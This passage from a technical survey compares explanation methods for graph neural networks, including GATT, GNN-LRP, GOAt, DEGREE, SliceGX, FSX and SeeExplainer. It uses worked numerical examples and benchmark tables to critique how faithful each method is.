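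The first term is the same for all of $v$'s neighbours. LeakyReLU and the softmax both preserve order, so the ranking of the neighbours depends only on $\mathbf{a}_2^{T} W h_u$, which does not involve $v$. Brody and colleagues call this static attention.

The receiving node can still change how sharply the head separates its neighbours. Suppose two neighbours have second terms of 1 and 3, and ignore the self-loop. If $v$'s own term is 0, the coefficients are 0.12 and 0.88. If $v$'s term is −4, the sums are −3 and −1, LeakyReLU shrinks them to −0.6 and −0.2, and the coefficients become 0.40 and 0.60. No value of $v$'s term can give the first neighbour the larger coefficient. With several heads, each head ranks neighbours in its own fixed order, but the order of the averaged coefficients can vary between receiving nodes because the sharpness varies.

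Brody and colleagues built a task that needs different orders. Each node in one group has to find the node in another group with the same letter and report that node's number. A GAT with one head could not fit even the training data. With eight heads it fitted the training data but generalised poorly. Their modified layer, GATv2, solved the task with a single head. It computes the score as

$$s_{vu} = \mathbf{a}^{T}\,\text{LeakyReLU}\big(W[h_v \,\|\, h_u]\big)$$

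so that the two nodes' features can interact before the network reduces them to one number.

Static attention is a weaker objection to attention-based explanations than it first seems, because it limits what the GAT itself can compute. If a GAT gives the same hub the most weight in every neighbourhood, a correct explanation should show that. But it would be wrong to tell a user that the hub is especially relevant to one particular node, because the hub outranks the same nodes in every neighbourhood they share.

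### Multiplying coefficients along paths

Some of the objections apply to averaging the attention coefficients, not to attention itself. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents GATT, a method that combines the coefficients following the network's computation. GATT produces a separate set of edge scores for each node whose prediction it explains.

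The method starts from the computation tree. The explained node is the root, and one level below it are all the nodes that send it a message in the last layer, including the node itself through its self-loop. The next level down contains the nodes that send messages to those nodes in the previous layer, and so on down to the input. The same edge can appear several times in the tree, and an edge next to the root usually appears more often than a distant one.

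For each appearance of an edge, GATT takes the coefficient in that layer and multiplies it by all the coefficients on the way up to the root. It then adds up the results. If $A^{(m)}$ is the matrix of layer $m$'s coefficients, with $\alpha^{(m)}_{wu}$ in row $w$ and column $u$, the score of the edge from $u$ to $w$ for the prediction at $v$ is

$$\phi^{v}_{u \to w} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(m+1)}\big]_{vw}\; \alpha^{(m)}_{wu}$$

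For the last layer, $m = L$, the product in brackets is the identity matrix, so only edges that lead directly into $v$ count.

Shin and colleagues illustrate this with a two-layer GAT on the Infection dataset. The prediction to explain is for node 27, and node 40 is one of its neighbours. Node 27's attention coefficient for node 40 is 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The first-layer message must also pass through node 27's self-loop in the second layer, which has a coefficient of 0.25, so the edge's score is $0.25 + 0.9 \cdot 0.25 = 0.475$.

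Node 70 is a neighbour of node 40 and lies two steps from node 27. Suppose node 40 gives node 70 an attention coefficient of 0.9 in both layers.

| Edge | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Average | GATT score for node 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 40 to 27 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.475 |
| From 70 to 40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.225 |

The average ranks the distant edge first. But the message that node 70 sends to node 40 in the second layer arrives too late to reach node 27, so GATT leaves it out. The first-layer message does reach node 27, with a weight of $0.9 \cdot 0.25$.

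A node's coefficients sum to 1 in every layer, so the GATT scores for one prediction, self-loops included, add up to the number of layers. The scores show how attention was distributed across edges, but their total is no larger for a prediction that depended heavily on the graph than for one that hardly used it. GATT still does not account for the content of the messages. In a one-layer network its scores are the attention coefficients, so it would rank $c$ last in the example with the reversed attention vector.

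### Testing GATT on GAT and GATv2

Shin and colleagues tested how faithful GATT is on four citation networks and three small networks of university web pages. For 100 nodes in each, they weakened one edge at a time and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The table gives the correlation between that fall and the edge's score for two-layer models with one attention head.

| Dataset | GAT, GATT | GAT, averaged | GATv2, GATT | GATv2, averaged |
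|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| CiteSeer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| PubMed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

On the original GAT, GATT predicts the effect of an edge far better than averaging the attention coefficients does. This is good evidence that earlier studies underestimated attention because they combined the coefficients badly. However, GATT's scores are better at finding the few edges with large effects than at ordering the rest. On Arxiv, the rank correlation is only 0.26.

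The correlations nearly vanish on GATv2. Shin and colleagues attribute this to static attention, which makes a GAT's coefficients behave more predictably. Their test may also contribute to the drop. It weakens an edge by setting its score before the softmax to zero, but if the score was negative, this increases the edge's attention. The effect is small in a GAT, where LeakyReLU has already moved negative scores close to zero, but the final scores in GATv2 can be strongly negative. If three neighbours all have a score of −2 and one of them is set to zero, its coefficient rises from 0.33 to 0.79. Repeating the test with deleted edges would show how much of the drop on GATv2 is due to setting scores to zero.

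GATT still identifies which edges can flip a GATv2's prediction, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 on Cora, compared with 0.62 for the average. These figures are less reliable than the correlations because few edges flip a prediction. In the same test on PubMed, random scores had an area of 0.13, when about 0.5 would be expected.

Shin and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. On a two-layer GAT for Cora, adding up the coefficients for every appearance of an edge, without multiplying along paths, gave a correlation of 0.77. Full GATT reached 0.85 and the plain average 0.18. Multiplication mattered more with three layers, where the correlations were 0.64, 0.86 and 0.10 respectively. Much of the gain in the shallow network therefore comes from counting how often an edge appears in the tree, which depends on the graph and not on attention. A useful control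 would be to run GATT with uniform coefficients, $1/(d+1)$ for a node with $d$ neighbours. If this did almost as well, the trained attention would add little to the explanation.

The number of heads also matters. GATT averages the attention weights over the heads in each layer before it multiplies them. Going from one head to eight lowered the correlation in three-layer GATs from 0.86 to 0.70 on Cora and from 0.85 to 0.60 on PubMed, but changed it much less in two-layer GATs. Shin and colleagues suggest that some of the extra heads may not be useful. But when they kept only one head per layer in a three-layer, four-head GAT, the choice of head made almost no difference, which suggests the heads were very similar.

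For graph classification, Shin and colleagues score each edge with every node as the root and add up the scores, to match a sum readout. On MUTAG, GATT scored 0.87 at predicting which edges would flip the model's prediction, compared with 0.47 for the average. On a dataset of hospital contacts, the advantage nearly disappeared, with scores of 0.60 and 0.57.

### GATT and general explainers

The comparison with general explainers covers only plausibility, which is how well each method picks out the expected edges. It uses three-layer networks. FastDnX first trains a simpler network to imitate the GNN and then explains that network.

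| Explainer | GAT, BA-Shapes | GAT, Infection | GATv2, BA-Shapes | GATv2, Infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Averaged attention | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Plain gradients | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| PGExplainer | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| FastDnX | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

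GATT performs best on Infection for both networks, perhaps because the expected explanations there are paths. On BA-Shapes, plain gradients do as well as GATT. Shin and colleagues gave each node its degree as a feature on this dataset to make training easier, so their GAT could use information that constant features would not have provided.

On Infection, GATT matched the infection paths better for the GAT than for the GATv2, although the GATv2 classified 99.9% of test nodes correctly and the GAT 92.7%. The more accurate network may use the infected nodes' messages in ways that its attention coefficients do not reflect.

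Shin and colleagues did not run the faithfulness test on the general explainers, so it is unclear whether GATT describes a GAT's behaviour better than integrated gradients would. The test also favours attention-based methods, because it changes the same coefficients that GATT uses, and an edge with almost no attention has little influence to begin with.

GATT's advantage in speed is clearer. For 10,000 nodes of Arxiv, GATT took 15 minutes, while integrated gradients took over three hours, GNNExplainer over eight hours and PGExplainer almost fifteen hours. Plain gradients were faster, at four minutes. A batch version of GATT was faster than plain gradients on BA-Shapes but ran out of memory on Arxiv. GATT has no settings to tune and gives the same result every time, whereas GNNExplainer's results vary between reruns, which complicates comparisons.

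### Treating attention as fixed

An explainer can keep the paths and also take the messages into account. It runs the GAT normally, treats the attention coefficients as constants, and passes the prediction score back through the messages. With the coefficients fixed, each GAT layer is a weighted sum with known weights, much like a GCN layer, so the usual rules of relevance propagation apply.

These rules are meant to divide the score among the inputs without losing any of it. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (2026), which applies LRP to networks for graphs that change over time, requires the inputs' shares to add up to the prediction score. In a GAT with fixed attention, ReLU activations and no bias terms, multiplying each feature by its gradient already gives shares that add up to the score, at any depth. To fix the attention in code, the user only has to exclude the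 attention coefficients from the gradient computation. The GNN-LRP implementation described in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* excludes other quantities in the same way.

The next table compares four measures of importance in the running example, where the original attention vector is $(0, \ln 2)$ and the output is 3.15.

| Node | Attention coefficient | Feature × gradient, attention fixed | Feature × full gradient | Fall in output if the edge is deleted |
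|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.04 | – |
| $a$ (same for $b$) | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.06 | −0.21 |
| $c$ | 0.62 | 2.46 | 3.91 | 1.35 |
| Total | 1 | 3.15 | 3.99 | – |

The contributions add up to the output when attention is held fixed. With the full gradient, which includes the attention path, they sum to 3.99. Deletion also lets the attention change, and it assigns a negative value to $a$.

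An explainer that ignores changes in attention can give no credit to a node that affects the output. Suppose $v$ gives two neighbours a coefficient of 0.5 each, and they send messages of 0 and 4, so the output is 2. With attention fixed, the first neighbour contributes nothing. Yet deleting it would raise the output to 4, because all the attention would go to the other neighbour. Its attention coefficient indicates that it matters, but not that it lowers the output. GATT also ignores changes in attention in deeper networks, where a node's features in one layer also influence the attention in the next.

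### Changing the network to make it easier to explain

Other approaches change the training or the architecture. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) penalises attention that a node spreads over many neighbours. GNNExplainer gave the most faithful explanations on ordinary models, but the most faithful overall came from reading the attention weights of models trained with the penalty. The weights leave out less when attention is concentrated on a few neighbours. GNNExplainer hardly benefited from the penalty.

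*Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) also works on attention itself, aiming to make its interpretation stable and faithful in any attention-based GNN. Such approaches do not help explain a GAT already in use, because they require retraining, which produces a different model.

Kor Sade and colleagues go further and replace the GAT. They study question answering in which a GNN encodes part of a knowledge graph for a language model. Their encoder computes a separate contribution for each node and sums the contributions with weights that depend on distance, so the importance scores are exact parts of the output. When the retrieved graph covered a single step, the system's first answer was correct 28.5% of the time, compared with 29.7% with a GAT. With several steps, it slightly beat the GAT (29.3% against 28.2%) but trailed a GIN, which reached 34.1%. To make the scores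 exact, the encoder gives up the ability to represent some interactions between nodes.

Even exact contributions do not show which nodes a user can safely remove. When Kor Sade and colleagues kept only the 25 highest-scoring nodes in the multi-step setting, accuracy fell from 29.3% to 21.2%. The discarded nodes contributed little themselves, but they connected the important ones.

### When to use attention

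GATT is a good choice for an original GAT with two or three layers and few heads when users need explanations for thousands of nodes and want to know which routes the information took. Its speed and repeatability matter most in that setting, and its faithfulness results come from such networks. *Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation* (2025) repeats the sensible advice to check that changes in attention track changes in performance before treating attention as an explanation. For GATT, this check could involve deleting edges for a hundred nodes and comparing the results with GATT's scores, plain gradients and the uniform-attention version.

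A general explainer is the better choice for questions about a particular class, evidence against a prediction, or node features, because attention coefficients contain none of this information. It is also safer for GATv2 until someone has repeated the faithfulness test with deleted edges. The choice of general explainer makes a large difference. On GATs in the chemistry benchmark *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), SubgraphX averaged 0.82 and GNNExplainer 0.56. SubgraphX is therefore a reasonable first choice for molecules when there are few enough predictions for it to be practical to run.

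Attention is of little use for comparing a GAT with a GCN or a GIN, because GCNs and GINs have no attention coefficients. Comparing GATT on one network with GNNExplainer on another would repeat the flaw in the original attention baseline, which changed both the explainer and the model at once.

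## Explainers that follow each layer's computation

GATT traces paths through a GAT by multiplying attention coefficients. GCNs and GINs also send information along paths, so an explainer can write a network's output as a sum with one term for each path, then credit nodes and edges with the terms they take part in. GNN-LRP and GOAt both do this, and DEGREE does something similar for groups of nodes. These methods require knowing exactly what each layer computes, so someone has to work out the details again for every new type of layer.

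### A two-layer example

Suppose three nodes form a line, $p$–$q$–$r$, with the features 1, 2 and 3. In a two-layer GIN with $\epsilon = 0$, weights of 1 and no activation functions, each layer adds a node's value to its neighbours' values. The first layer gives $p$ the value $1 + 2 = 3$ and $q$ the value $1 + 2 + 3 = 6$. The second gives $p$ the value $3 + 6 = 9$.

Five walks end at $p$, and in the GIN each contributes its starting node's feature. A GCN also multiplies that feature by the two degree weights along the walk.

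| Walk | GIN contribution | GIN share | GCN contribution | GCN share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p \to p \to p$ | 1 | 11% | 0.25 | 16% |
| $q \to p \to p$ | 2 | 22% | 0.41 | 26% |
| $p \to q \to p$ | 1 | 11% | 0.17 | 10% |
| $q \to q \to p$ | 2 | 22% | 0.27 | 17% |
| $r \to q \to p$ | 3 | 33% | 0.50 | 31% |
| Total | 9 | | 1.60 | |

An edge's contribution in one layer is the sum of the contributions of the walks that cross it in that layer. In the GIN, the message from $q$ to $p$ contributes 2 in the first layer and 6 in the second. Masking only the second-layer message lowers the output by 6, from 9 to 3, and the gradient with respect to that message's mask is also 6.

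The gradient no longer equals the effect of removing the edge when one mask value $m$ covers the undirected edge between $p$ and $q$ in both layers. The walk $p \to q \to p$ crosses that edge twice, so the output becomes $1 + 7m + m^2$. At $m = 1$ the gradient is 9, but removing the edge lowers the output by 8. Even a network without activation functions can therefore respond nonlinearly to an ordinary edge mask.

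In the GCN, gradients match the effect of removing a message within a layer only if the degree weights stay fixed. Masking the second-layer message from $q$ to $p$ lowers the output by 0.94. Deleting the message and recomputing the degrees lowers the output by 0.28, because the weight that $p$ gives itself rises from 1/2 to 1.

### GNN-LRP's rules

GNN-LRP divides the output by passing it back through the layers. For a GCN with ReLU activations, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, give a rule that amounts to

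$$R_{(v,j) \to (u,i)} = \frac{\lambda_{vu}\, h_{u,i}\, W^{\uparrow}_{ij}}{\sum_{u',i'} \lambda_{vu'}\, h_{u',i'}\, W^{\uparrow}_{i'j}}\; R_{v,j}$$

Here $R_{v,j}$ is the relevance of the $j$-th entry of node $v$'s vector, and the left side is the part of that relevance assigned to the $i$-th entry of node $u$'s vector. $\lambda_{vu}$ is the degree weight, and $W_{ij}$ is the trained weight from entry $i$ to entry $j$. The arrow marks the LRP-$\gamma$ adjustment, which multiplies positive weights by $1 + \gamma$. In the linear GIN above, the rule divides 9 into 3 for $p$ and 6 for $q$, then divides the 6 into 1, 2 and 3, which reproduces the table.

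The value of $\gamma$ matters when some weights are negative. Suppose a unit receives 3 through a positive weight and −2 through a negative one, for a total of 1. With $\gamma = 0$, the rule assigns 300% of the unit's relevance to the first input and −200% to the second. With $\gamma = 1$, the positive input counts as 6 and the shares become 150% and −50%. A larger $\gamma$ therefore makes the shares less extreme, but they reflect the network's arithmetic less closely.

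Xiong and colleagues decrease $\gamma$ linearly from 3 in the first layer to 0 in the last, so a two-layer network uses 3 and 0, while a four-layer network uses 3, 2, 1 and 0. Comparing a shallow GIN with a deeper GCN under this setting would change the explainer as well as the model.

A GIN needs a different rule because its neighbour weights $\lambda$ are 1, with $1 + \epsilon$ for the node itself, and because its inner network may have a hidden layer. The relevance must pass back through the inner network at node $v$ before the rule divides it among $v$ and its neighbours. This extra step adds no walks, because it takes place within one node. For a GAT, fixed attention coefficients can serve as $\lambda$.

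*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* justifies GNN-LRP with Deep Taylor Decomposition, a framework also used to justify ordinary LRP. The readout also needs a rule for distributing relevance. A sum or a mean can divide relevance among all the nodes, but a maximum would normally send the relevance of each entry in its output to the node that supplied that entry.

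The rule's fractions sum to 1 for each unit, so the relevances of all walks should add up to the output. Checking this total is a quick test of code for a new layer type. If the total is wrong, the code or the derivation contains an error. A correct total is weaker evidence that both are right, because dividing relevance equally among all inputs would also produce it.

GNN-LRP can also score a group of nodes by adding up the scores of the walks that stay inside it. In the example, the group of $p$ and $q$ receives 6 of the GIN's 9 units. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* computes these totals layer by layer instead of listing every walk.

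### Searching for the strongest walks

The number of walks grows exponentially with depth. For a four-layer network, a graph with 1,000 nodes has $1{,}000^5$, or $10^{15}$, possible node sequences, although most do not follow real edges. Xiong and colleagues search for the most relevant walks without scoring all of them.

The approximate method, AMP-ave, starts at the output and works back towards the input. For each node in the layer below, it keeps the best next step towards the output, judged by relevance summed over the entries of the node's vector. This approximation is accurate when earlier layers divide the relevance of those entries in similar ways. A separate method finds walks between individual vector entries exactly, but many weak walks between entries can add up to one strong walk between nodes.

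The table gives computation times in seconds for the small graphs of BA-2motif and for an Infection dataset with 1,000 nodes per graph.

| Method | BA-2motif | Infection |
|---|---|---|
| AMP-ave, best walk | 0.003 | 0.14 |
| AMP-ave, best 25 walks | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| AMP-ave, best 1,000 walks | 2.6 | 86 |
| Integrated gradients on edges | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.37 | 61 |
| GNN-LRP, every walk | 16 | over $10^{11}$ |

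Scoring every walk on Infection would take more than 3,000 years. The network predicted who would be infected after four steps with 82.5% accuracy, close to the best possible 83.1%. AMP-ave's top five walks included the true chain of infection 94% of the time. Xiong and colleagues also built chains from the edges that integrated gradients ranked highest, but this worked less well.

These results do not compare architectures on the same datasets. Xiong and colleagues used three-layer GINs for BA-2motif and two molecule datasets, and a three-layer GCN for sentences. They describe the Infection network as a GCN in one passage and as a GIN in another. On the four datasets other than Infection, AMP-ave recovered the true top walks well with $\gamma$ of at least 0.2, so the search works on both layer types. Determining whether GNN-LRP's explanations are equally good on both would require testing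 them on the same dataset.

Later, He and colleagues proposed another search and tested it on a four-layer GraphSAGE network that sums over neighbours. For nodes with a single correct infection path, it recovered 99.1% of the paths, compared with 91.1% for AMP-ave, in about the same time. However, they used plain gradients ($\gamma = 0$). Xiong and colleagues had already found AMP-ave inaccurate at this setting, which they do not recommend, so the gap could be smaller in normal use.

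He and colleagues call their search exact, but the published algorithm keeps only one partial walk for each node in each layer, so it can discard a walk that would later score higher. Suppose two partial walks back from the output meet at a node whose vector is $(1, 1)$, with gradients of $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. Their scores are 3 and 2, so the search discards the second. Now suppose three neighbours each supply a third of the vector's first entry, and one of them supplies all of the second entry. Extending the kept walk gives a score of at most 1, while extending the discarded walk would have given 2.

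### GOAt and DEGREE

GOAt, short for Graph Output Attribution, expands the output into products of individual numbers. He and colleagues describe its treatment of ReLU, which depends on an activation pattern:

$$P = \begin{cases} x/z & \text{if } z \neq 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $z$ is a unit's value before the activation and $x$ its value afterwards. For ReLU, $P$ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. With these patterns fixed, a ReLU network becomes a sum of products, each containing one input feature and the edges, trained weights and activation patterns along a path.

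GOAt divides each product equally among its distinct factors. Adding ReLU to the earlier GIN changes nothing, because every value is positive. The product for the walk $r \to q \to p$ has seven factors: one feature, two edges, two trained weights and two activation patterns. Its value is 3, so each factor gets $3/7$, or about 0.43. GOAt then makes further corrections, because changing an edge can switch a unit on or off. It also separates out the contribution of bias terms.

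The factors in each product depend on the architecture. Giving each of the two GIN layers a hidden layer adds two trained weights and two activation patterns to every product, so an edge's share of a walk falls from 1/7 to 1/11. This mostly leaves the ranking of edges unchanged, but it makes the raw scores unsuitable for comparing networks. Normalisation layers and the final classifier also add factors. In a GAT, the attention coefficient would be another factor, and a complete derivation would have to divide its credit among the features that determine it.

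He and colleagues note that GOAt usually requires expert knowledge of the model's parameters and careful calculation. They also prove that each product, before the corrections, equals the gradient-based relevance of a walk between individual vector entries. Software written for relevance propagation can therefore do part of GOAt's calculation. The proof covers a ReLU network that sums over neighbours, so it applies more directly to a simple GIN or GraphConv than to a GAT.

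DEGREE, a 2022 method by Feng, Liu and colleagues, tracks how much of the output comes from a chosen group of nodes. It splits every vector into a part from the group and a part from everything else. In a GCN layer, the two parts are easy to keep separate until the activation, because the degree weights are constants and each part can be summed on its own. The same is true of a GIN layer, but a hidden layer in its inner network adds another activation where the parts mix.

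At each activation, the method needs a rule for dividing the result. If the group supplies 3 and the rest supplies −2, ReLU returns 1, which can be divided between them in more than one way. In a GAT the problem arises earlier, because the softmax combines scores from both parts before the layer builds any messages. Adapting DEGREE means deciding whether to divide the attention coefficients or treat them as fixed, and the choice can change which nodes get credit.

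### Where GNNExplainer follows the gradient's sign

He and colleagues also use path decomposition to relate GNNExplainer to much simpler methods. Their theory assumes a network that sorts nodes into two classes, sums over each node's neighbours, has no bias terms, and applies no activation after the last layer. They prove that, for a network with a single linear layer, GNNExplainer's ideal subgraph contains exactly the edges that contribute positively to the predicted class.

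With more layers, an edge's best mask value still depends only on the sign of its gradient, as long as that sign never changes, so an edge that adds 0.1 to the score can end up with the same mask value as one that adds 5. The proof covers one edge at a time, but GNNExplainer adjusts all the edges together, so an edge's gradient can also change sign when the other edges' mask values change.

He and colleagues first tested this on graphs of 2,000 nodes, with ten red, ten blue and the rest grey. A one-layer linear network predicted whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's masks nearly matched a mask that gave 1 to every edge with a clearly positive gradient and 0 to the rest, with a cosine similarity of 0.998. When the network predicted red, GNNExplainer gave values near zero to edges to both blue and grey nodes, although only the edges to blue nodes counted against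 the prediction.

Running GNNExplainer a second time with the opposite class as its target recovers the missing information. The first mask minus the second had a similarity of 0.97 with the raw gradients. This method finds evidence against a two-class prediction with only one extra run and no new rule for the layer. It may not work with more classes, because when He and colleagues added a third colour, even the raw gradients were no longer negative for edges to the other colours.

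On Infection, with four layers and ReLU activations, the similarity between GNNExplainer and the positive-gradient mask was 0.85. If 72% of the edges have positive gradients, a mask that keeps every edge also scores $\sqrt{0.72} = 0.85$, so the result is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. He et al. include a full mask and random edges among their baselines for this reason, and any repeat of the comparison on a GIN should include them too.

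He et al. trained GCNs, GATs and GINs on real data and found that GNNExplainer's masks tended to resemble the positive-gradient mask, even in graph classification, where almost all edges broke the condition on gradient signs. They suggest that GNNExplainer's penalties favour small masks with values near 0 or 1, so it may keep edges whose gradients are positive on the full graph even if those gradients later change sign. The theorem does not guarantee this resemblance for a GIN that classifies molecules, so it is worth checking on a sample of graphs.

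He and colleagues also prove that gradients and edge removal agree exactly in a linear network if each layer has its own masks. In such a network, removing several edges from the same layer changes the output by the sum of their contributions. To extend this to ReLU networks, they assume that every unit is active independently and with the same probability. The network then behaves linearly on average, but an explanation concerns one input, for which the active units are fixed and usually related to one another.

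Gradients and masking agree in the last layer of a GCN or GAT that classifies nodes, provided no activation follows, because masks applied to the messages there affect the output linearly. This holds even if the earlier layers are highly nonlinear. In a GIN whose inner network has a hidden layer, the two can disagree even in the last layer. Suppose the last inner network in the line example computes $\text{ReLU}(s - 8)$ from the sum $s$, which is 9, so the output is 1. The gradient for the message from $q$ to $p$ is 6, but masking that message lowers the output by only 1.

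In earlier layers of a GAT, the agreement fails even without activation functions, because the masks also affect later attention.

### SliceGX

Several newer methods examine the network's internals without needing a separate derivation for each layer type. This makes them easier to run on different architectures, but none of them has a built-in requirement like GNN-LRP's that the shares add up to the output whatever the layer.

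*SliceGX* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains what a network has computed by a particular layer. It keeps the first $l$ layers and connects them directly to the original classifier without retraining. A subgraph can count as an explanation at layer $l$ if the full network and the shortened one both predict the original label from it, and the shortened network also predicts that label from the whole graph. A subgraph can also count if removing it changes the label in both networks.

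SliceGX chooses nodes by combining two scores. One counts how many nodes the chosen set influences, based on derivatives of the vectors at layer $l$ with respect to the input features. The other counts how many nearby nodes have clearly different vectors, so that the explanation does not consist only of similar nodes. A greedy search adds nodes in pairs. If no selection passes the label test, SliceGX returns the whole neighbourhood.

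Yu and colleagues trained three-layer GCNs on six node-classification datasets. On Cora, removing SliceGX's explanation lowered the predicted probability by 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the next best method, FlowX. Keeping only the explanation lowered it by 0.05, compared with 0.10 for SubgraphX. SliceGX was also 6 to 55 times faster than the other methods.

The explanations could be large, however, because the limit was 5% of the graph's nodes, which is 135 on Cora and about 44 on Tree-Cycles, a binary tree with rings attached. An ordinary node inside that tree has at most 22 nodes within three steps, counting itself but not nodes reached through rings or extra edges. SliceGX's perfect sufficiency on Tree-Cycles may therefore come partly from including nearly everything the network could use.

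Yu and colleagues say that SliceGX also applies to GIN and GAT, and they ran it on both, but their comparison with other explainers uses GCN. Shortening a GIN could cause more trouble than shortening a GCN. In the wrapped grid from the discussion of shrinking sums, a classifier trained on the two-layer GIN's values near 25 would receive 5 from the shortened GIN, whereas a GCN's values would stay at 1. The label test rejects some bad results, but a classifier can still predict the right label from values unlike its training data.

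### FSX

*FSX* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) weakens one message at a time, in one layer, and records how much the output changes. It keeps the 20% of messages with the largest effects and builds a subgraph from the edges that carried them. It then scores the subgraph's nodes with a variant of the Shapley value, adding nodes in 100 random orders and giving more weight to combinations that contain important messages.

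If the weakening factor is zero, FSX's first stage is the layer-by-layer edge removal that He and colleagues analyse, except that FSX ignores the sign of the change. In a linear network, one gradient computation would give the same ranking. The FSX paper describes this stage as a single forward pass, but its algorithm reruns the network for every message. A molecule with 30 bonds has 60 directed edges, so a three-layer network needs 180 runs, though many can run in parallel.

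The FSX paper's experiments all use a three-layer GIN, although its abstract refers to several architectures. Feng and colleagues report that FSX has better fidelity than FlowX, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and the Shapley-based GraphEXT in most comparisons across two molecule datasets and two sentiment datasets. These results show that FSX can work well on GIN, which is useful because many methods started with other networks, but they don't show whether FSX transfers to GCN or GAT.

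Running FSX on a GAT would also require deciding whether to scale down the sender's vector before or after the softmax, a choice that does not arise in a GIN. FSX needs no mathematical derivation for a GAT, but two reasonable implementations could select different messages.

### SeeExplainer and its comparison of GCN and GIN

*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents SeeExplainer, which uses only the graph and the model's outputs. It first divides the graph into groups called granular balls. In a graph of $n$ nodes, the $\sqrt{n}$ nodes with the most neighbours are the starting centres, and each remaining node joins a nearby centre. SeeExplainer then splits a ball in two if the sum of the halves' edge-to-node ratios is greater than the whole ball's ratio.

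This can keep related edges together, as in a nitro group, which has three atoms and two bonds and therefore a ratio of 2/3. Splitting off one oxygen would leave two parts with ratios of 1/2 and 0, which add up to less than 2/3, so a ball containing just this group stays whole. SeeExplainer then removes each ball, and each edge between balls, and records the change in the model's output. It keeps every piece whose removal lowers the output by more than the average effect of deleting one edge.

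The division into balls does not depend on the model, so the explainer starts with the same candidate pieces for a GCN and a GIN. This removes one source of disagreement between their explanations, but it could also hide a real difference if the two networks use different parts of the same ball.

The SeeExplainer paper tests seven explainers on GCNs and GINs across ten real graph-classification datasets. Each explainer's score is the drop in the model's output when the explanation is removed, minus the drop when only the explanation is kept, so higher is better. The table shows average scores across the datasets. GraphLIME is a surrogate method, and the usual form of EiG-Search scores edges by removing them one at a time.

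| Explainer | Average on GCN | Average on GIN | Datasets where GIN scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 7.6 | 9.4 | 6 of 10 |
| PGExplainer | 6.6 | 9.1 | 7 of 10 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.2 | 12.1 | 4 of 10 |
| GraphLIME | 8.9 | 16.5 | 9 of 10 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.7 | 5.6 | 7 of 10 |
| EiG-Search | 43.9 | 39.6 | 4 of 10 |
| SeeExplainer | 66.5 | 68.9 | 5 of 10 |

Scores do not generally drop from GCN to GIN here. PGExplainer does slightly better on GIN, although it did worse on GIN throughout the graph-classification results of Longa and colleagues. DeepLIFT's lower GIN average comes entirely from one protein dataset, DD, where it scored −53. SeeExplainer has similar averages on the two architectures, but its scores on individual datasets differ widely between them. On ENZYMES it scored 69 on the GIN and 39 on the GCN, while on BZR it scored 55 on the GIN and 76 on the GCN.

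The comparison has several weaknesses. The networks often differ in depth; on DD, the GIN has one layer and the GCN has three. On ENZYMES, which has six classes, mean accuracy was only 40% for GIN and 34% for GCN. DeepLIFT and GNNExplainer score within 0.7 points of each other on the GCNs for every dataset, but their scores differ widely on several GINs. Such close agreement is odd for two unrelated methods and makes their GCN results hard to trust.

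SeeExplainer's large lead over the other explainers may partly reflect the size of its explanations. It returns the same subgraph at every size limit, so its score hardly changes, whereas EiG-Search has to stay within the limit. SeeExplainer's threshold also favours large explanations. If every edge in a graph contributed equally and independently, any ball with two or more edges would exceed the average effect of one edge, and SeeExplainer would keep it. Measuring its subgraphs on each network and giving the other explainers the same number of edges would show how much of the lead comes from choosing better edges.
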